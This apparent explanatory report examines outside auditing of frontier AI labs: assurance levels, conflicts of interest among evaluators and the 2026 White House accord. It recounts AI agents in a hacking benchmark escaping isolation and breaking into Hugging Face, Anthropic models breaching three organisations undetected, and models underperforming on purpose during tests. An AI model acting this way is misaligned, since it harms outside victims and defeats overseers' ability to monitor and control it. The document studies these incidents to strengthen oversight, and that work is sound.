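# Can independent firms verify AI systems? Incentives, access and the market for outside assurance

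## Third-party verification of AI and who does it

In third-party verification of AI, people outside an AI company check the company's claims about its systems. It matters most for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These labs test their own models before release and publish summaries of the results. Customers, insurers, legislators and the public can read the summaries, but they rarely see the evidence behind them. A small number of nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes now examine some of that evidence, mostly by private agreement with the labs and without common rules.

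### What a lab claims and what it keeps back

The summary is usually a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and known risks. Some of its claims concern what the model can and cannot do, such as the claim that it gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen. Others concern safeguards, meaning the model's training to refuse certain requests and the classifiers (automatic filters) that block dangerous questions and answers. Alignment claims are about whether the model does what its developers and users intend, even when it could do something else without being caught. Security claims are about the lab itself, especially whether a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

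Anyone with an account can try to use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards. But the account gives access to only one version of the model, with every filter switched on. The test logs, the training data, the unfiltered version and the record of who approved the release stay inside the company.

Commercial secrecy explains part of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons, which would hold even for a lab with nothing to hide. A detailed account of how a model might help with a chemical weapon would be useful to someone who wants one, so labs already withhold such threat models. Labs also run some systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers, and tests of the public product reveal little about either. Privacy law limits access to some datasets, and export controls can restrict which foreign nationals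 see certain information. A capable model may also underperform on purpose during a test, and a tester who sees only its final answers will struggle to notice. Brundage and colleagues want labs to publish more, but they doubt that publication alone can justify trust, because much of the evidence should stay confidential and takes an expert to interpret. They prefer an arrangement like a financial audit, in which an outsider reads the confidential material and publishes a conclusion.

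### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification, assurance

People in the field use these words loosely, but the differences between them matter. Suppose a lab says its new model's safeguards block attempts to get help with biological weapons.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Here a tester might send the model several hundred dangerous requests, some plain and some in disguise, and count how many get a useful answer. The count holds for the conditions of the test. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, made this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026): it is very difficult to know whether such results tell anyone much about other settings. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it.)

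*Verification*, in the strict sense, means confirming that a specific claim is true. If a lab reports that its filters stopped 98 per cent of attempts, a verifier asks for the logs, reruns a sample of the tests and checks that the tested model is the one customers receive.

An *audit* checks a company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. The auditor in this example would want to know whether the lab's policy requires the filters on every product, whether somebody switched them off for a large customer, who can approve such an exception, and what the lab did the last time a filter failed.

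*Certification* is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or company meets a published standard, often for a fixed period. A buyer who sees the certificate learns that the safeguards passed, but not necessarily by how much. *Assurance* is justified confidence in a claim that someone other than the company relies on, and all this work is meant to produce it. A hospital relies on assurance when it adopts the model because of an audit report.

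It also matters who does the checking. A first-party check is done by the lab itself, as when its safety team attacks the filters. A second-party check is done by a customer, such as a bank whose security staff attack the filters before it licenses the model. The bank has good reason to look hard, but it looks at its own intended use and will probably keep the findings to itself. A third-party check is done by a body that neither develops nor buys the model. That body may still depend on the lab for fees, access and next year's contract, so a third-party check is not necessarily independent.

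An accurate check can still mislead, because labs rarely run only the system that was tested. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen, any of which could invalidate the claim about biological weapons. The auditor may examine the flagship chatbot while a preview build for business partners runs with weaker filters. The lab may relax a filter's threshold the week after the test. A model that refuses a dangerous question in one chat may still help a person who spreads the question over several. And good filters give little protection if a thief can copy the weights and run the model without the filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as individual models.

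### The AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Financial auditors deal with this by stating whether they offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a longer scale for frontier AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can catch | Feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
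|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Early to mid-2026 |
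| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, internal communications on safety; authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

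At AAL-1, the auditor of the biological-weapons safeguards could report that its testers spent three weeks on the versions they received and could not get past the filters. If the lab had supplied a better-protected version than the one it sells, the auditor would probably not find out. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the lab's tests and compares a statistical signature of the model under audit with that of the model in public use. The comparison rules out the simplest substitution, but the auditor still assumes that the areas it did not sample resemble the ones it did, and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

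AAL-3 removes most of that assumption. Auditors can examine any part of the company, automatic monitoring would flag a change to the filters, and a finding lapses when the system changes significantly. A very suspicious outsider could still object that the company might have tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 audits are therefore designed to work even if the company has ample resources and takes every chance to cheat. They are modeled on the verification of arms-control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues envision using them for agreements such as one between the United States and China on AI safety standards.

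The requirements for auditors also rise with the level. At AAL-1, auditors need only make ordinary disclosures of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they must also spread their income across clients and observe waiting periods when staff move between auditor and lab. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement costs $1 million or more, and the two higher levels cost several million dollars a year.

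They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might mean any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, and ask for research and pilots. They judge that the best work at the time reached AAL-1, and cite an early example in which METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Most work fell short of that level. In December 2025 the typical outside evaluator had the same access as an ordinary user, tested a model once, and examined the model far more than it examined the company.

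Practice has changed since then. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is long enough for AAL-2, but the access may not be broad enough. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected to its narrow scope.

The scale is a proposal and deserves some caution. Several of its co-authors work for organizations that could gain from its adoption: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate models, and the AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard for insuring AI. According to a note in the paper, co-authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor an employer's endorsement. The dates for the higher levels depend on investment that had not yet happened. Brundage and colleagues also concede that some other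 professions would not call work at AAL-1 an audit, so a lab that advertises an "independent audit" at that level is using the term loosely.

### Who does the checking

The field is small. Evaluators "mostly operate as nonprofits", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but commercial firms and two government institutes do much of the work.

| Body | Kind | Work |
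|---|---|---|
| METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) | Nonprofit | Tests what AI agents can do on their own; reviews labs' risk reports |
| Apollo Research | Research group that also offers a product | Tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Studies model behaviour and looks for gaps in labs' own evaluations |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems |
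| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Tests whether models give dangerous help in biology |
| Irregular | Commercial | Tests models' ability to attack computer systems, and the defences against them |
| Vals AI | Commercial | Compares models on professional tasks such as legal and financial work |
| Goodfire | Commercial | Examines the inner workings of models |
| Accenture | Commercial | Consultancy that advises large companies on AI, among much else |
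| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government | Tests frontier models, often before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government | Tests frontier models and works on standards |
| AVERI (AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) | Nonprofit | Promotes audits and develops standards for them |

The nonprofit label fits Apollo Research least well, since its website promotes a product called Watcher alongside its research. Goodfire is on the list because OpenAI chose it as an outside assessor. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the "primary audience" for its work there is OpenAI's own researchers, although the company will also publish what it discovers. This work is useful, but closer to technical help for the lab than to assurance for anyone else.

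AVERI's purpose is to get others to perform audits and labs to accept them. Unlike the rest, it does not mainly carry out audits itself. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works there.

The two government institutes have the clearest record of practical results. Brundage and colleagues say the institutes' pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. But they doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because few can hire and keep enough specialists or match the industry's pace. They also think it would be dangerous to give one institution so much power over AI. They prefer private auditors supervised by a public body, though no such body yet exists for AI. Company accounts are audited this way, under public authorities that set the rules and can punish negligent auditors.

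### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the closest thing to a common commitment in the United States. It followed a series of incidents, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

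The six agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside check, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they reveal. For the outside check, each company is to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

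That wording gives the companies a lot of discretion. An evaluator who tests one model for three weeks would seem to satisfy it as well as an auditor who spends a year on the whole company. Performance is also measured against the company's own intentions, so an assessor could truthfully report that a weak filter works as designed. The signatories promised to meet and develop standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could help design a lab's controls and then approve them. Avani Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules, but the omissions she describes are plain from the document's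 text.

The accord is a voluntary promise, not a statute, and it creates no new regulatory requirement. Nobody can enforce it against a signatory that breaks its word and hires no auditor. Trump called it "morally binding" and described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that turning the four steps into law might later make sense.

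After a meeting with the six companies on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that they had agreed to hire an external auditor under the accord by 31 December, and that each would aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's report of the meeting, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, mentions no criteria for who counts as an auditor. OpenAI has gone furthest in naming its evaluators. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, introduced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors, and the company linked their work to its commitments under the accord. Anthropic had pledged to embed outside evaluators before the signing. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not appear to have publicly named an evaluator by early December.

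## What makes a verifier's incentives different from a lab's

The White House accord does not define "independent". A verifier can be free of a lab in one respect and tied to it in another, so it helps to consider each tie separately rather than treat independence as all or nothing, as people tend to do. A tie matters if it gives the verifier, or someone who works there, a reason to prefer one finding to another regardless of the evidence.

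### Seven ties between verifier and lab

The most familiar tie between a lab and an evaluator is ownership. A lab that owns part of an evaluator has a say in its budget and leadership. Evaluators can also own shares in a lab, and they lose money if their own report lowers the value of those shares. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider this particularly likely in AI, because some evaluators come from AI companies and usually have to wait before they can sell their shares.

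An evaluator that relies on *fees* may lose its next contract if it criticises the client, and the risk grows with the client's share of its income. Labs can also pay in kind. Thorough testing uses many tokens, the chunks of text by which labs bill for their models, and some labs give evaluators tokens for free. Free tokens can't cover salaries, but an evaluator without them has to buy tokens or do less research.

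*Selection and dismissal* can bias the public record even if every evaluator is honest and unpaid. Suppose five evaluators would reach somewhat different conclusions about the same model. A lab that picks the most lenient one gets a favourable report without pressuring anyone. Evaluators can also guess what sort of record gets them picked. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers, which experts have raised as a concern.

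A verifier may earn far more from other business with a lab than from evaluating its models, which gives it a reason to keep the lab happy. For example, a consultancy might earn a small fee for testing a model and a large one for installing it. Advising the lab creates a less obvious conflict, because an evaluator that helped write the lab's safety policy would have to criticize its own work to find fault with the policy.

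*Access* is the tie that evaluators find hardest to escape, because a lab can end their work by not renewing that access. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. This gives SecureBio some reason to please Anthropic, though it may well write exactly what it would have written anyway.

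*Careers* can tie individual evaluators to labs. An evaluator who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to impress it. One who used to work there may go easy on friends or bear a grudge. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work" for the lab or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this leaves out anyone who resigned last month, has just finished a consulting job or has a pending job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

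The last tie, *shared beliefs and social circle*, need not involve money. If evaluators and lab staff have the same friends and assumptions, some questions will never occur to either. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the links between AI companies, the Forum's members and charities associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. He found the same investors, donors and staff in all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a fossil-fuel charity funded the inspectors.

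The comparison is fair as far as appearances go, but his map records connections and doesn't show that they distorted any findings. It is also unclear which way any distortion would go, since evaluators who believe AI is extremely dangerous could err towards alarm as easily as towards reassurance. The more likely problem is a narrow agenda, in which evaluators and labs agree that loss of control over AI is the main risk to study and spend less time on others, such as fraud.

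### Incentives that differ, oppose or reward accuracy

A verifier with none of these ties has no reason to flatter the lab. That does not give it a reason to be right.

Some verifiers have incentives that differ from a lab's without opposing them. A university researcher on a public salary gains nothing when a model sells well, but may prefer a test that makes an interesting paper to one that settles whether the model is safe. A charity may find that frightening results bring in more donations. Other verifiers have opposed incentives, meaning they gain when the lab looks bad. These include rival labs, investors who have bet against the company's shares and lawyers suing it.

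An incentive is *tied to accuracy* if the verifier loses by being wrong in either direction. Forecasters have a precise version of this, the Brier score. Suppose an evaluator privately puts the chance that attackers will break a lab's safeguards within a year at *p*, and publishes the figure *r*. When the year is up it pays a penalty equal to the square of the gap between *r* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the safeguards broke and 0 if they held. The penalty it should expect is

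*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

and this is smallest when *r* equals *p*. If the evaluator really believes 30 per cent and says so, it expects a penalty of 0.21. Saying 10 per cent to please the lab raises that to 0.25, and saying 90 per cent to please the lab's rivals raises it to 0.57.

Evaluators of frontier AI rarely have incentives tied so directly to accuracy. An insurer comes close, because it pays out if it underestimates a risk and loses customers if it overestimates one. For others the nearest substitute is reputation, which only works if mistakes come to light. Thousands of users will attack a model's filters in the week after release, so an evaluator who wrongly called them strong will probably be found out. The incentive to be accurate is weakest for the gravest risks, because disasters are rare and a model wrongly judged unlikely to cause one will usually get through the year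 without incident.

A rival lab makes a poor verifier. OpenAI has the expertise to examine Anthropic's models and would gain customers if they turned out to be unsafe, so it would look hard for flaws. But outsiders could not tell whether it was exaggerating the flaws it reported. Only its favorable findings would be convincing, because it would have no reason to fake them.

Anthropic could not sensibly open its files to a competitor. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended redactions from a METR report by saying the details might give others "a road map" for going faster. Labs also build similar products by similar methods, and all of them might suffer if a damning report led to strict regulation, so two labs that reviewed each other every year could easily become lenient with each other.

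A rival can also exert influence through the evaluator. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman points out that it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose any equity the competitor holds. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's assessors. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology are stricter. They treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant, and a panel member with such a tie cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

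Donations raise the same problem in a milder form. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce received nothing directly from either company, and its donors have no editorial control. But Transluce now assesses OpenAI, and readers should know that a critical report could benefit Anthropic, whose employees donated more.

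### Five hard cases

METR has gone further than most evaluators to cut its financial ties to labs. METR says it takes no payment for risk assessments and is funded by donations, which it cannot accept from employees of frontier labs. It does use "significant free tokens" from the labs. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), by contrast, argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation under a clear conflict-of-interest policy.

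An evaluator that refuses a lab's money may still make allowances for the lab because it needs access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides direct evidence of this. It examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. METR is unusually frank that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise, which any company could leave without public notice. It also affected smaller decisions, such as how readily METR contested redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests they were false.

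METR has other ties to developers. It has advised them on their safety policies, which an evaluator may later have to judge. Its founder, Beth Barnes, was a researcher at OpenAI for three years, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, though she says she was one of the company's most openly critical employees. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman reports that one of its evaluators was in talks about a job at Anthropic during an assessment of the company in autumn 2026.

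While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR concluded in that same assessment that the company's published risk report "overall understates" how much its AI development was speeding up. So access and a possible job did not prevent criticism. This is not a perfect test, because investors may like to hear that a company's research is accelerating, even if safety campaigners do not.

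When anyone can download a model, METR can also evaluate it without the lab's permission. METR's *Featured Research* lists its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having had "no company involvement". METR doesn't rely on the company for access in such evaluations, but it can't learn from them what goes on inside the company.

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for this directly, although it thinks funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture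 on embedded evaluation* (2026) counts that experience as a qualification, since Accenture knows how companies use the models. But it also gives Accenture a commercial interest in the results, because a report that put customers off Claude could lose Accenture consulting work.

On the day the two companies announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. A lab should not own or govern them, they should have no "other significant commercial business" with it, and no payment should depend on their findings. Accenture seems to meet the first condition, and nothing public suggests it breaches the third. The second is doubtful because a joint investment of this size may count as other business. But Accenture has many other clients, so it would not collapse if Anthropic dropped it. Those clients would also have reason to complain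 if it approved a model that later harmed them, which gives it some incentive to be accurate.

Hugging Face was only in early discussions with Anthropic in mid-October 2026, so its role remains hypothetical. The month before, Nvidia had confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia sells chips to AI labs, and it could sell fewer if a finding led Anthropic to halt a large training run. But Hugging Face also hosts models that anyone can download, some of which compete with Claude, so it might gain if a closed model looked unsafe. These interests conflict, but there is no reason to think they cancel out, and readers of a Hugging Face report would struggle to tell which way to correct for them.

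A **state institute** does not depend on fees from labs or hold shares in them, but the government that runs it may want the national AI industry to win. The network of government institutes changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI".

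A government that wants to promote its own AI companies might withhold an unfavourable report about one of them and publicise the faults of a foreign competitor. This possibility is a reason for caution, not evidence that any institute has done so. Governments also have a reason not to rig tests, since customers are unlikely to trust a product for long if its tests were rigged. Still, an American institute's criticism of an American lab deserves more weight than its criticism of a Chinese one, because criticising an American lab goes against its government's interest.

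**AVERI**'s ties to AI companies matter because it helps decide what counts as a good audit. It does little auditing itself, so it has few findings that those ties could bias. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading labs and some from the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

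Brundage says the lab employees know what goes on inside and want more accountability. That is plausible, and a donation from a worried engineer clearly differs from one approved by the company's board. But employees often own shares in their employers, which would benefit from a lenient standard. A demanding standard might bring business to the AI Underwriting Company. Geoff Ralston, former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given to both AVERI and METR, a small example of how few people fund this field.

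| Tie | METR | Accenture | Hugging Face (in talks) | State institute | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and equity | Nonprofit | No lab owner | Nvidia, a supplier to labs, is buying it | State body | Nonprofit |
| Fees | No payment for assessments; free tokens | Anthropic pays directly | Not announced | Public money | Donations, some from lab employees |
| Selection and dismissal | Lab agrees to each engagement | Anthropic chose it | Anthropic would choose it | Government, not the lab, appoints it | Rarely applies |
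| Other business | Has advised labs on safety policies | Helps customers adopt AI; joint investment | Hosts competing models | Government may also be a customer | A funder could profit from audits |
| Access | Strong tie, with acknowledged effects | Strong tie | Would need it | Needed for unreleased models | Weak tie |
| Careers | Founder from OpenAI; one evaluator in job talks with Anthropic | Not known | Not known | Staff may leave for labs | Founder from OpenAI |
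| Beliefs and circle | Shares donors and staff with other safety groups | Favours adoption of AI | Favours open models | Favours national industry | Shares a donor with METR |

### Anthropic's criteria

The independence test in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The test covers ownership and the worst conflicts of interest from fees and other business, but it is weaker on the remaining conflicts.

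"Dependence" is a high threshold. A small evaluator that gets half its income from Anthropic would count as dependent, but a company as large as Accenture could earn a great deal from Anthropic without depending on it. In their letter, the researchers set a stricter standard, objecting to significant business even if the evaluator could survive without it.

It is also unclear what "operationally" covers. If it includes access, almost every evaluator fails, including METR, because none can do this work unless the lab gives it access. If it doesn't, the criteria omit the tie with the best evidence behind it. An evaluator could also meet every criterion and still have several reasons to be lenient. Anthropic can choose its evaluators, and the equity rule covers the company under evaluation but not its rivals. The criteria also allow job offers, past employment and shared donors, since these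 don't make an organisation dependent in any ordinary sense.

### Can anyone be free of every tie?

A strict rule against any ties to AI labs would disqualify nearly everyone who can do the work. People learn how frontier models fail by working on them, often at a lab, and the few who learn elsewhere tend to know people who learned at one. Someone with no connections to the industry, such as a retired judge, would be independent but would not know what to look for. The rule would therefore lead to either no verification or bad verification.

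The usual reply is that ties need managing, and other professions have long managed theirs. The first step is disclosure. METR, in a conflict policy that Bak-Coleman quotes, asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would "have materially less trust in the assessment". Transluce's percentages show how specific a disclosure can be. But disclosure doesn't remove the tie, and a reader who learns that a third of an evaluator's revenue came from one lab's employees still has to guess how much less to trust the report.

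Rules can limit some ties between verifiers and developers. Transluce bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. The cardiologists' rule is a useful model for AI because it lets an expert with a conflict of interest explain the technical evidence while others decide what to conclude from it. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period, so that nobody becomes too attached to one company, and giving them a protected channel for reporting interference.

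Adding a verifier who lacks a particular tie to the lab can also offset that tie. If METR, a state institute and a paid consultancy all examine the same safeguards and agree, fees can't easily explain their agreement, because only the consultancy receives them. The method fails when all the verifiers share the same tie. Anthropic's current evaluators have different sources of funding, but Anthropic chose all of them and each depends on it for access.

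## The argument that labs cannot vouch for themselves

Making verifiers independent of labs takes money and effort, and is worthwhile only if a lab's own word is not enough. The argument that it isn't enough has four premises: labs know more about their systems than anyone else, they gain from deploying them early, the public cannot inspect the evidence behind their safety claims, and people should therefore believe those claims only if someone with different incentives has checked them. The fourth premise partly follows from the other three, but it also assumes that the checker is competent, which events in 2026 have put in doubt.

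### What labs know and what they stand to gain

The first premise is less obvious than it looks. A lab trains the model, keeps the logs and employs the people who built it, but in July 2026 OpenAI turned out to know surprisingly little about what its own models were doing. It was measuring their hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent (a model that carries out a task on its own with software tools) has to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards and ran the agents on isolated computers. Some agents still reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

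Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents. A monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff had traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had noticed the agents' messages in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not grasp their significance.

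So a critic can fairly say that the premise gives labs too much credit, but the premise is about what a lab can find out. Once OpenAI looked, it could reconstruct months of activity from records that nobody else had. Ignorance also weakens a lab's assurances, because an honest company can make a false claim if it hasn't looked. A verifier therefore has to search for what the lab has missed as well as anything it may be hiding.

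The second premise, that labs gain from early deployment, leaves out what they lose when their systems cause harm. Customers leave, victims sue and regulators scrutinize them. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to lock away the research model responsible for most of the attack and to delete major training runs. A company that hopes to be in business for decades has good reason to avoid such losses.

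But these costs come later than the gains, and only if someone traces the harm to the lab. Suppose a lab suspects a flaw in a new model, and delaying release to fix it would cost $200 million in sales. Releasing it anyway carries a 20 per cent chance of harm that would cost the lab $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. If victims can always trace the harm, the lab expects to lose $400 million by releasing, so it waits. If they can trace it only three times in ten, the expected loss falls to $120 million and the lab releases. These figures are invented, but in general such costs, like the risk to a verifier's reputation, deter least where harm is rare, delayed or hard to trace. A lab also can't lose more than it owns, so in a catastrophe other people would lose far more than the lab.

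The premise also needs to include what labs gain from developing models quickly, whether or not they sell them. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so pressure to get that model to market can't explain why the warnings went unheeded.

### Why publication is not enough

If the problem is that the public cannot see the evidence, labs could publish it. OpenAI released a 37-page report on the incident, and Hugging Face had already published its own, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. Any security expert can check reports like these for mistakes without signing a contract.

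The lab still decides what its report includes. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report contained no code and left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Publishing everything would not have helped most readers much, because the record of the attack consisted of over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, make a more basic objection: the public has no way to know what it isn't being told. They say people learned of the summer's hacking failures only because the companies involved chose to disclose them. That isn't quite fair for the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face itself reported five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. It fits Anthropic better. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its records and found that its models had broken into three outside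 organisations months earlier without anyone detecting it at the time. Freedman and Hadfield support a bill in Congress that would license outside verifiers, but the Anthropic case supports their objection independently of the bill.

The word "only" makes the fourth premise too strong. People sensibly believe some claims that nobody has checked, especially claims that hurt whoever makes them. OpenAI, for example, had no reason to invent a story in which its own agents attacked another company. The premise is more defensible if it covers only reassuring claims, such as "our safeguards work", which a lab would like people to believe whether or not they are true. Even then, it isn't enough for the checker to have different incentives from the lab, because an honest checker may still miss the problem.

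### How far a favourable review should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how incentives and competence combine. Let *p* be the probability that a safety claim is true before anyone reviews it. Let *a* be the chance that the reviewer passes a true claim, and *b* the chance that it passes a false one. After a pass, the probability that the claim is true becomes

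*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The numerator is the chance that the claim is true and passes, and the denominator is the chance that it passes whether or not it is true.

The table assumes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true, so *p* is 0.8. Each reviewer passes 95 per cent of the true claims, or 760, but the reviewers differ in how many of the 200 false claims they pass. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured *a* or *b* for any reviewer of frontier AI.

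| Reviewer | *b* | False claims passed | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under pressure from the lab | 0.7 | 140 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Independent, but sees too little | 0.6 | 120 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Independent and capable | 0.2 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

A pass from the capable reviewer cuts the chance that the claim is false from one in five to one in twenty. A pass from the reviewer under pressure barely lowers it. A pass from an independent reviewer without enough access lowers it only slightly more, because even an honest reviewer will pass a claim if they can't see its flaws.

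The formula also makes precise the charge that labs cannot vouch for themselves. If a lab would announce that its model is safe whether or not it was, *a* and *b* are both 1. The announcement then carries no information, even if the lab is not lying, and belief stays at 0.8.

A fail halves belief in the claim, from 0.8 to 0.4, even when it comes from the reviewer under pressure, but this only helps people who hear about it. A second reviewer helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two passes from independent reviewers who each see too little would raise belief to 0.91, but if both worked from the same incomplete files, the second pass would add almost nothing.

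People who already trust the labs will see less value in outside verification. Someone who starts with *p* at 0.99 ends at 0.993 after a pass from the reviewer under pressure and at 0.998 after a pass from the capable reviewer. That gap is not worth a million-dollar audit for a writing assistant. It may be for a safeguard against biological weapons, because the remaining chance of error is more than two-thirds lower after the capable reviewer's pass than after the other's. Someone who starts at 0.5 would end at 0.58 or 0.83, a difference that matters for almost any product. Some of the disagreement about outside verification therefore comes from different starting values of *p*.

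### The investigation at OpenAI

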